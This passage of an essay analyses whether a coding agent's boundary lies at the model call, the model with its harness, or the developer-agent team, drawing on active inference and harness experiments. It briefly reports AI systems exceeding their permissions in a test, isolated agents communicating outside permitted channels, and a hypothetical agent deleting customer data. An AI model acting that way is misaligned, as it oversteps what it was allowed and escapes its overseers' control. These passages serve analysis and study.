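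Memory is also less connected to the model than it looks, because text outside the context is "invisible to the model", as the *Guide* puts it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent's identity. It defines the state of the software around a model by the context, the memory, the retrieved documents and some policy settings, and counts an ingredient of the agent's identity as active only if it can affect the next inference. If an agent is supposed to care about privacy, for example, words about privacy have to appear in the context. An unread instruction in memory is outside the blanket of the next call but inside the blanket of the model and harness.

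A harness can also separate the past from the future. *MarkovSim* (2026) takes its name from the Markov property, which holds when the future depends on the past only through the present state. Its harness for engineering simulations writes a record to memory as the work proceeds and builds a compact context from that record at fixed points in the workflow. Later work is supposed to depend on the history only through this context and whatever the agent retrieves from memory. In three runs on each of six problems, 16 of the 18 runs succeeded, and the context stayed within bounds in all 18. This is good evidence that a compact context is usually enough for such work, but it doesn't show that the context and memory screen off everything that came before, because the simulation's files can also carry traces of the past.

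*FOCUS* (2026), which trains agents by restarting them from intermediate points, keeps these traces explicitly. Its harness saves the model's context separately from the state of the task, the workspace and whatever else it needs to resume a run. *Compaction* shortens a long context but leaves the other saved state unchanged. Both the context and this other state are needed to screen off the past. In the checkout example, a file the agent edited an hour ago can make a test fail now, even if compaction has removed every mention of the edit.

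The present message, reply, tool call and tool result do not even screen off the agent from its surroundings. Suppose that an hour ago the agent renamed a function, choosing between two names with equal probability. Its memory and the repository both contain the new name, but nothing now crossing the boundary mentions it. Anyone who reads the memory can tell which name is in the repository, so there is one bit of dependence across the supposed blanket. Conditioning on the complete record of tool calls removes this dependence, because the record contains the edit. As in Virgo, Rosas and Biehl's example of a memorised phone number, only the history of what crossed the boundary forms a blanket.

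Even the full history isn't enough if someone can bypass the boundary. If the agent keeps its notes in an ordinary file, the developer can edit them and so affect the inside without sending a message or a tool result. We could count the edit as another sensory state, or move the boundary inward and treat the notes as external, like a web page the agent consults. We could also move the boundary outward. If the agent works on a private copy of the repository, we could count the copy as internal, and the agent's edits would cross the boundary only when it published them.

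### Why the transcript is not enough

The transcript of a developer's messages and an agent's replies does not necessarily separate the two. It contains everything they tell each other, but they can also share information that neither has told the other.

Suppose that a fair coin lies where the developer can see it and a camera can show it to the agent. Each records the result, and each record is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the other. They never exchange a message. Their records agree with probability

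0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

whereas unrelated guesses would agree half the time. If the developer's record says heads, the probability that the agent's also does rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The transcript is empty, so it can't screen off one record from the other. The coin can. For someone who knows that it landed heads, the probability that the agent recorded heads is 0.9, whatever the developer wrote. Agreement is no less common once the coin is known, but the developer's record no longer helps to predict the agent's.

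Waade and colleagues point out that independence across a blanket is statistical and not necessarily causal. The coin illustrates the converse, since neither record influences the other and yet the two are statistically dependent. In ordinary work, an out-of-date code comment stating that prices include tax could play the same role as the coin. If both parties read it, both may plan a fix that leaves the tax out, and a reader of the transcript would not see why they made the same mistake.

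The blanket of the model and harness handles this case because it also includes the tool results. Everything the agent knows about the coin came through the camera, so someone who has the camera's report can predict the agent's record without asking the developer.

The blanket must also include the tool calls. If we know only that the test now passes, learning that the developer was at lunch makes it much more likely that the agent's memory contains a note about the fix. Conditioning on the tool calls removes this dependence because they record what the agent did.

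All this assumes that the list of channels is complete. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A diagram of the permitted channels therefore shows the blankets the designers intended, which may differ from those of the running system.

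### Whether active inference describes the agent

Active inference requires more than a blanket around the model and harness. The inside must also look as if it is inferring the causes of its sensory states and acting on what it infers. In 2024, *Active inference goes to school* objected that the language models of the time did not learn actively or engage with the world on their own. As late as August 2025, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston wrote in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that people mostly used AI through chatbots and that systems acting as "agents" were still to come.

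The objection is weaker against a coding agent. When an agent runs a test to find out why the checkout fails, it chooses its own evidence, and the result affects what it does next. This is the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues found missing, though it takes seconds and changes the context instead of the weights. They had already counted web search and in-context learning as a minimal version of it, but denied that these closed the loop, because what a model did after deployment did not affect its later training. That reason concerns how later models are trained, so it doesn't count against treating the model and its harness as a unit that acts and perceives.

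*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) draws a deeper distinction between a language model, which predicts text from the preceding text and the statistics of language, and a biological agent, whose predictions of its own sensations must also fit the steady state in which it survives. The lizard's model, for example, favours warm skin. It's not clear what a coding agent expects in this sense. One could say it expects the checkout test to pass and acts accordingly. But the developer supplied that expectation an hour ago, and the agent stops once the test passes, so it has a goal for the session rather than a steady state it must maintain.

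Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, avoid the issue by using active inference as a design principle. They start from the fact that users rarely say everything that an agent needs to know. The unknown part of the task is the hidden state, and the agent can ask a question, retrieve a document or call a tool to learn more about it. The replies are its observations. Under some simplifying assumptions, an action a that gathers information is worth taking when

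I(a) > λ × c(a)

where I is the number of bits that the agent expects to gain, c is the cost, and λ is how many bits a unit of cost has to buy. Say that the checkout failure has four equally likely causes. A test that narrows them down to one pair or the other yields 1 bit. A test that only confirms or rules out one of the four yields about 0.81 bits. If each costs the equivalent of 0.9 bits, the agent should run the first and skip the second.

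Dutta and colleagues tested the approach on seven language models with a version of Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify one of 25 to 300 items. They treat active inference as a way to design the part of an agent that gathers context, and they do not claim that it differs in kind from reinforcement learning. A system could therefore follow their rule whether or not the language model inside it is an active-inference agent. Among the actions they list, a question to the developer is an active state of the model and harness, while a search of the agent's own memory is an internal event, yet the same formula scores both.

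*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, by Hashash, Thomas and colleagues including Friston (2026), makes the stronger claim that language models' frequent improvement on hard problems when they spend more computation is a simplified special case of active inference. Hashash and colleagues compare the router in OpenAI's GPT-5, which determined when a query needed extra reasoning, to a signal of prediction error. But they object that GPT-5 has no grounded model of the world that could produce such a signal. They also object that neither GPT-5 nor the three robotic and visual systems they discuss keeps updating its policy and world model after training.

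Their evidence comes from a simulated driving task, so it doesn't test the claim about language models. The objection about updating is correct for frozen weights. But if last week's notes lead the coding agent to try a different fix today, the model and harness together have changed their behaviour through experience. So whether the system learns after deployment depends on which boundary one means.

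Researchers disagree more sharply about what active inference would lead a language-model agent to do. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that a model with a closed loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) proposes building hierarchies of specialised agents with Markov blankets between them, and argues that the drive to minimise surprise makes such agents more responsive to correction. Minimising surprise could lead to either outcome, depending on the agent's expectations, which a Markov blanket doesn't determine. An agent can lower its surprise by accepting corrections if it expects people to correct it, or by pushing its plan through if it expects the plan to succeed.

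### Moving the developer inside

To treat the developer and the coding agent as a team, we move the developer inside the boundary. The messages and replies between them, which were the agent's sensory and active states, become internal. The agent's tool calls and results still cross the boundary. So do the developer's own dealings with the rest of the world, such as reading an email from a customer or editing a file by hand. Here is how the variables change sides, with the weights treated as known:

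| Variable | Single call | Model and harness | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | internal | internal | internal |
| Context | sensory | internal | internal |
| Output | active | internal | internal |
| Memory | external | internal | internal |
| Developer's message | external | sensory | internal |
| Reply to the developer | external | active | internal |
| Tool result | external | sensory | sensory |
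| Tool call | external | active | active |
| What the developer knows and wants | external | external | internal |
| The developer's own dealings with the world | external | external | sensory and active |
| Repository, test server, other people | external | external | external |

The last two columns again refer to whole histories. The team's boundary also depends on whether the repository is internal or external, since both members change it and read each other's changes. Under de Vries's conditions for a collective agent, such a shared space counts as internal. But colleagues can also change the repository, so it raises the same problem as the passing lanes in his football example. In the table, the repository is external, which avoids this problem.

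In human-computer interaction, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein's *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (2024) similarly models a user and a computer as two active-inference agents, each with its own Markov blanket and each part of the other's environment. Each can affect the other's blanket only through that environment. A designer can also model only one side. For example, *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) treats a person looking at a data visualisation as an agent who chooses informative actions, whereas traditional models treat the viewer as a passive processor of visual input.

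In another of Murray-Smith and colleagues' arrangements, the active-inference agent sits between a user and an existing system, and both are its environment. Applied to the coding agent, this puts the boundary around the harness but not the model, so the memory and the scheduler are internal. The contexts sent to the model are active states and the outputs it returns are sensory states, the reverse of their roles for a single call. This boundary can make sense because the model may run on another company's servers and the developer may replace it halfway through the task.

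Murray-Smith and colleagues are particularly interested in how the boundary between person and machine moves. When people hand over part of a task, they stop controlling some active states and stop attending to some sensory ones, which in effect "pulls in" their Markov blanket. For example, suppose the coding agent's harness runs a command only if the developer approves it. The tool call then has two parents, the model's output and the developer's decision. Because the decision is the tool call's other parent, it belongs to the blanket of the model and harness.

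Once the developer switches to automatic approval, the decision no longer affects anything and drops out of the agent's blanket. The developer's own blanket loses the proposed command as a sensory state and the approval as an active state, as Murray-Smith and colleagues describe. The team's blanket stays the same, because proposals and approvals passed between its members and were already internal. A developer can therefore give up a great deal of control over the agent without changing the team's boundary.

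Murray-Smith and colleagues suggest that researchers could detect such shifts by inferring blankets from data, which would show how the boundary between person and computer varies across settings. Their proposal is theoretical, and they present no implementation or results. They expect that getting enough data will be a problem for small groups of users, but less of one for products that record how people use them.

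A coding agent's harness can log every context, output and tool call, but nearly all of this data is about the agent. The log records the developer mostly through messages and approvals, which are already part of the blanket. An algorithm that used only the log would have no variable for what the developer was thinking or had read on another screen, so it could not detect that the developer and the agent had both relied on the same out-of-date comment.

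## Whether anything ranks the model, the harness or the team first

Even with a complete log of the checkout repair, the agent could be a single model call, the model with its harness, or the team of model, harness and developer. The criteria that separate whole cells from half-cells might also rank these candidates. But nobody seems to have measured the relevant quantities for a coding agent, so for now any ranking is a prediction based on how the software works.

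### Where the criteria point

If the candidates are ranked by how completely a boundary screens off the inside from the outside, the single model call comes first, because its context and output screen off its activations completely once the weights are known. The model with its harness does as well only if the boundary includes its whole history, and a team probably does worse because no log covers most of what the developer does. But this test is too easy to pass. The call's context and output screen off half of its activations as completely as all of them, and a pocket calculator's keystrokes and display screen off its inner workings just as well.

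The criterion of choosing actions by their expected results ranks the model with its harness above a single call. A call may pass the threshold, since it can compare several fixes in its text before settling on one. But it can't try a fix, see the test fail and revise the plan, as the model with its harness can. The team can do all of this too, so the criterion doesn't rank the model and harness above the team.

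Organisational closure excludes the software. A harness can restart a crashed process, but people pay for the electricity and replace the disks. The team contains one system that produces itself, the developer, but that doesn't make the team self-producing. The agent needs the developer, whereas the developer would go on eating and sleeping if the agent vanished tomorrow. Closure therefore seems to favour the developer alone. (If the developer's income depends on the agent's work, the loop does extend to the agent, but only under a time limit of months.)

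If lasting longer counts as evidence for one's own existence, the developer again has more evidence than a call that lasts seconds or a session that lasts hours. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) offers a fourth candidate. It draws the boundary around an agent's lasting identity, memory and code, and treats the model, the harness and the server as replaceable. Someone who moves an assistant from a laptop to a server and changes its model may well regard it as the same assistant. But the paper also notes that if two processes load copies of the same memory, it is unclear whether both are the original.

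Self-prediction is harder to apply. Successive calls have similar activations because the harness supplies nearly the same context each time, so a call might score well on the basic measure. Its score falls to zero on the version that discounts what the environment supplies, because the stored context and output already contain any information the activations carry about the next call. The model with its harness stores its own notes, so it should score above zero.

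| Criterion | Likely to favour | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Tight screening | the single call | hidden state that carries over from one call to the next |
| Planning by expected results | model and harness, or the team | plans written in one call do as well as plans revised after each result |
| Organisational closure | the developer alone | an agent that pays for and repairs its own servers |
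| Long-run evidence | the developer, or the stored memory | memories that people discard with every change of model |
| Self-prediction | the team at least ties on the basic measure | a different winner once shared information is discounted |
| Economical description | depends on the recording | the same boundary wins for many kinds of recording |
| Exclusion rule | probably part of the developer's brain | a higher value for the whole team |

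### Changing the harness

Experiments that replace one part and keep the rest the same can at least show whether the behaviour depends on that part. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that earlier studies of coding agents often used a different model in each harness, and so could not separate the model's effect from the harness's.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. These are the best scores across several settings for how much the model reasons. With both harnesses at the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between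 calls and condenses long histories.

GPT-6 Astra's high score seems to have required both the newer model and the harness, though the technology site TNW credited only the harness in its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness, well above its best score in the standard one. But similar help did much less for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining past reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's figures for Astra come from a different set of games, so the comparison is rough, but the harness alone can hardly explain a gap of about 60 points.

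How much a harness matters also depends on conditions such as the size of the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 coding tasks. One gave the model the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled and intervened when the work stalled. With a small context window, the second configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a large window, the results on the same benchmark were close. Lewis recommends treating a benchmark as a test of the model and harness together.

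Over a wider range of systems, the model may matter more than the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores span 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness. Twelve scores usually span a wider range than five, even when both sets are equally variable. If the scores follow a bell curve, correcting for this reduces the ratio between the two ranges from about 3.4 to about 2.5. Most of the harness comparisons are also single runs, so neither ratio is very reliable.

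There is better evidence that the effects of model and harness aren't additive. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran several models, each in a harness associated with its own family and in Inspect, a harness common to all of them. DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better in its own harness, while GLM's did 6.8 points worse. Qwen's overall success differed by less than three points between the two harnesses, but the outcome differed in 134 of 570 cases, with 75 succeeding only in Qwen's own harness and 59 only in Inspect. Some of these outcomes would probably also have differed between two runs in the same harness.

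This interaction gives some support to treating the model and harness as one unit, if the criterion is economical description. If each harness added the same number of points to every model, 16 numbers would describe all 60 pairings of twelve models and five harnesses. With strong interactions, many pairings need their own number. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness, and measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the harness, their interaction and chance. But a statistical interaction doesn't make two things one agent. For example, wheat and soil are separate things, even though some varieties of wheat do well in clay and others in sand.

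### Which habits survive a change

Success rates give little information about how an agent works. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), models that solve the same share of tasks can take different paths through the code.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tried to identify 24 models from their habits as coding agents. They gave each model small tasks that show whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from a failed command, and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. On one task, a DeepSeek model edited the file and replied, a Kimi model reread the file before replying, and a MiniMax model ran the tests. In each of three harnesses, the method identified the right model 91 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing.

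This is good evidence that the weights affect behaviour whatever the harness. It is weaker evidence that a particular habit persists when the harness changes, because Wang and colleagues fitted a separate set of reference habits for each harness. Similarly, someone could learn to recognise people's pencil writing and, separately, their brushwork, without being able to match a person's pencil writing to their brushwork. However, some kinds of behaviour, such as inspecting files and planning checks, helped identify models in both of the harnesses that Wang and colleagues compared on this point.

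A harness can also suppress most of a model's habits. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) counted the recurring procedures used by an older model, Claude 3.5. The model had 42 in a harness that let it choose its steps, but only one in Agentless, which follows a fixed workflow. It solved 40.7 per cent of tasks in Agentless and 23.9 per cent in the other harness. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found a milder effect in a generic shell harness, where models edit files largely through shell commands and short Python scripts.

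Habits can also pass from one set of weights to another. Oderinwale found that a model trained on the work of Claude 3.7 resembled its teacher about twice as closely as other pairs of models resembled each other. So a habit may depend on the weights without being unique to them.

### Changing the model and keeping the memory

Someone who draws the boundary around an agent's lasting memory would expect the agent to survive a change of model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this with 96 workplace dilemmas. They gave three models the same description of a rule-following assistant and the same three invented memories of resisting pressure. Each agent stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, chose an action, and then faced a challenge to its choice.

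Every model professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. Their decisions differed somewhat:

| Model | Complied after the challenge | Effect of the description and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +1.2 points, within chance |
| GLM | 93.8% | −0.2 points, within chance |

Kang and colleagues conclude that identity survives some changes of model but not others. The difference of 3.3 points between Gemma and GLM is fairly convincing. The difference of 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek is less convincing, because its 95 per cent confidence interval starts at 0.1 and they did not correct for testing several pairs. Their claim that identity survived the change between GLM and DeepSeek is a little too strong. The measured difference was only 0.7 points, but the interval extends to 3.5, so the true difference could be as large as the one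 measured between GLM and Gemma.

The effect of the stored text matters more for drawing a boundary. The same words changed Gemma's behaviour but made no detectable difference to the other two models, so we cannot tell what a memory contributes without knowing which model will read it. But these memories were invented, and notes that an agent had built up over months with one model might lose more when moved to another, or might carry over more of the agent.

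There is less evidence about goals than about habits. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went past the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If both models ran in the same harness, the difference in weights produced a large change in something close to an agent's aims, though the evidence is OpenAI's test of its own models.

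### What the human contributes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how much agents still depend on people. The company classified the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would probably need. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

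The figure supports treating the researcher and the agent as a team for long tasks, but it doesn't show that most of those tasks needed the researcher's help. An intervention might rescue a failing task or only rename a variable. Nearly half of the successful tasks may have involved no intervention, though a person still chose those tasks.

### Why dependence does not locate the agent

We can't always identify the agent by adding up what each part contributes and choosing the largest contributor, because one part's contribution can depend on another. Suppose a coding agent solves 80 per cent of its tasks with a good model and a good harness, but only 20 per cent if either is poor. Replacing either one with a poor version lowers the score by 60 points. If we credited each part with that drop, the two would account for 120 points of a score of 80.

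Even a fair way of dividing the credit wouldn't reveal the boundary, because how much a part affects the behaviour doesn't determine whether it belongs to the agent. A test server that returned random reports would ruin the checkout repair as thoroughly as a bad model would, but few people would call the server part of the agent. Conversely, Lewis's two configurations gave similar results when the context window was large, but the harness was still part of the system.

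Asking the agent doesn't help either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments on a persistent agent with a persona called Paul, built on Anthropic's Claude. When asked who was speaking, the agent answered Claude in some replies and, in others, Paul with a version of Claude "under the hood". What a system writes about its identity depends on its context and weights, like everything else it writes.

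### No boundary ranks first

Since the criteria disagree and the experiments show dependence on every part, one could conclude that none of the candidates ranks first. A single call, a model with its harness and a team would then be different systems with different properties. "This is only a tool" could be true of one and false of another, so a speaker would have to say which system they meant.

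A reasonable default is that nothing ranks the model, the harness or the team first. The disagreement among the criteria doesn't prove this, because one of them may still be right. To prove it, someone would have to argue that planning, self-production and the other criteria are equally good tests of agency, or that none of them is a test of it.

### The ranking depends on the question

Another answer is that each boundary ranks first for some purpose. Murray-Smith and colleagues ask who the agent is when a person uses a computer, and their answer depends on the task. A designer who wants to simulate how people will use a product can model the user as the agent. An engineer who wants a product to adapt to its user can build the product as the agent, and can include a model of a user who is also predicting the product.

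The model and harness together are the natural unit for predicting a score on ARC-AGI-3, since neither determines the score alone. The weights are more useful for predicting what thousands of separate copies will have in common. Judging by OpenAI's figures, a forecast for a task that would take a person most of a day should include whoever will be supervising.

Someone who wants to change the behaviour may need another boundary. If a coding agent often skips its tests, its developer can have the harness run them after every edit, whichever model it uses. Adding memories of good conduct is less dependable, since Kang and colleagues found that these helped only one of their three models. Retraining the weights would affect every product that uses them, which is useful if the fault is common but risky otherwise.

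Assigning responsibility doesn't require a unique agent, because several people can share responsibility for one harm. Suppose the developer turns on automatic approval and the agent then deletes a table of customer orders. The model generated the command, the harness ran it, and the developer had removed the check that might have stopped it. Blame depends on what the developer and the two companies that made the model and the harness could have foreseen and prevented, and on what they owed the customers. Calling the software a tool doesn't settle who is responsible, since people can be responsible for making a dangerous tool as well as for misusing one.

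This answer fits the evidence best for practical purposes. But a boundary can be useful for a forecast without enclosing an agent, which is also a weakness of pluralism about organisms. This answer also makes it easy to change boundaries mid-argument. A company could advertise a model's score in its best harness, then after an accident describe the product as a function that turns text into text. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they are about different systems.

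### Ranking with the help of a theory

A single boundary can rank first if someone adds a theory of what an agent is. For example, López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory requires an agent to produce itself. In this tradition, the purpose of a hammer or a thermostat comes from its user or designer, while the purposes of an organism's parts come from what they do to keep the organism going. Of everything in the checkout scenario, only the people clearly qualify as agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't claim that the source of purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine, so their theory leaves room for artificial agents of a kind that doesn't yet exist.

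Someone who thinks that only organisms are agents can deny that a coding agent is truly an agent without saying that it is only a tool. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, similarly reserve the term "agential" for self-producing systems, and think that only living things currently qualify. They call systems built on language models "agentic", because these give an impression of autonomy and goals, and they keep a separate category for tools that give no such impression. The distinction between agentic systems and tools is a little unstable, since the impression depends partly on who is looking.

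Other theories would rank the candidates differently. If agency means revising plans in light of results, the model with its harness ranks above the single call, and the coding agent is more than a tool, even though one of its calls might be only that. If agency depends on a continuing mind, the boundary might lie around the model's unbroken internal processing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers a model that is writing a line of verse and has already planned its last word, "rabbit". If another model takes over mid-line, it receives the text so far but not the stored activations that carried the plan. The paper takes this as strong evidence that such a conversation contains successive minds rather than one continuing agent. However, the new model might form the same plan from the same text, and a theory based on lasting memory and purposes would then give no reason to count two agents.

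Which boundary ranks first depends on the theory one uses, and someone who prefers another theory will rank the same systems differently even if they agree on every measurement. A claim that a system is only a tool is therefore much clearer when it specifies the model, the harness, what the system may do without approval, and what the speaker means by an agent. For example, people can check the claim "This model, answering one question without tools or memory, is a tool" against a stated theory. If the developer then lets the harness run commands all night, that claim no longer covers the system in use, even though the model's weights are the same.
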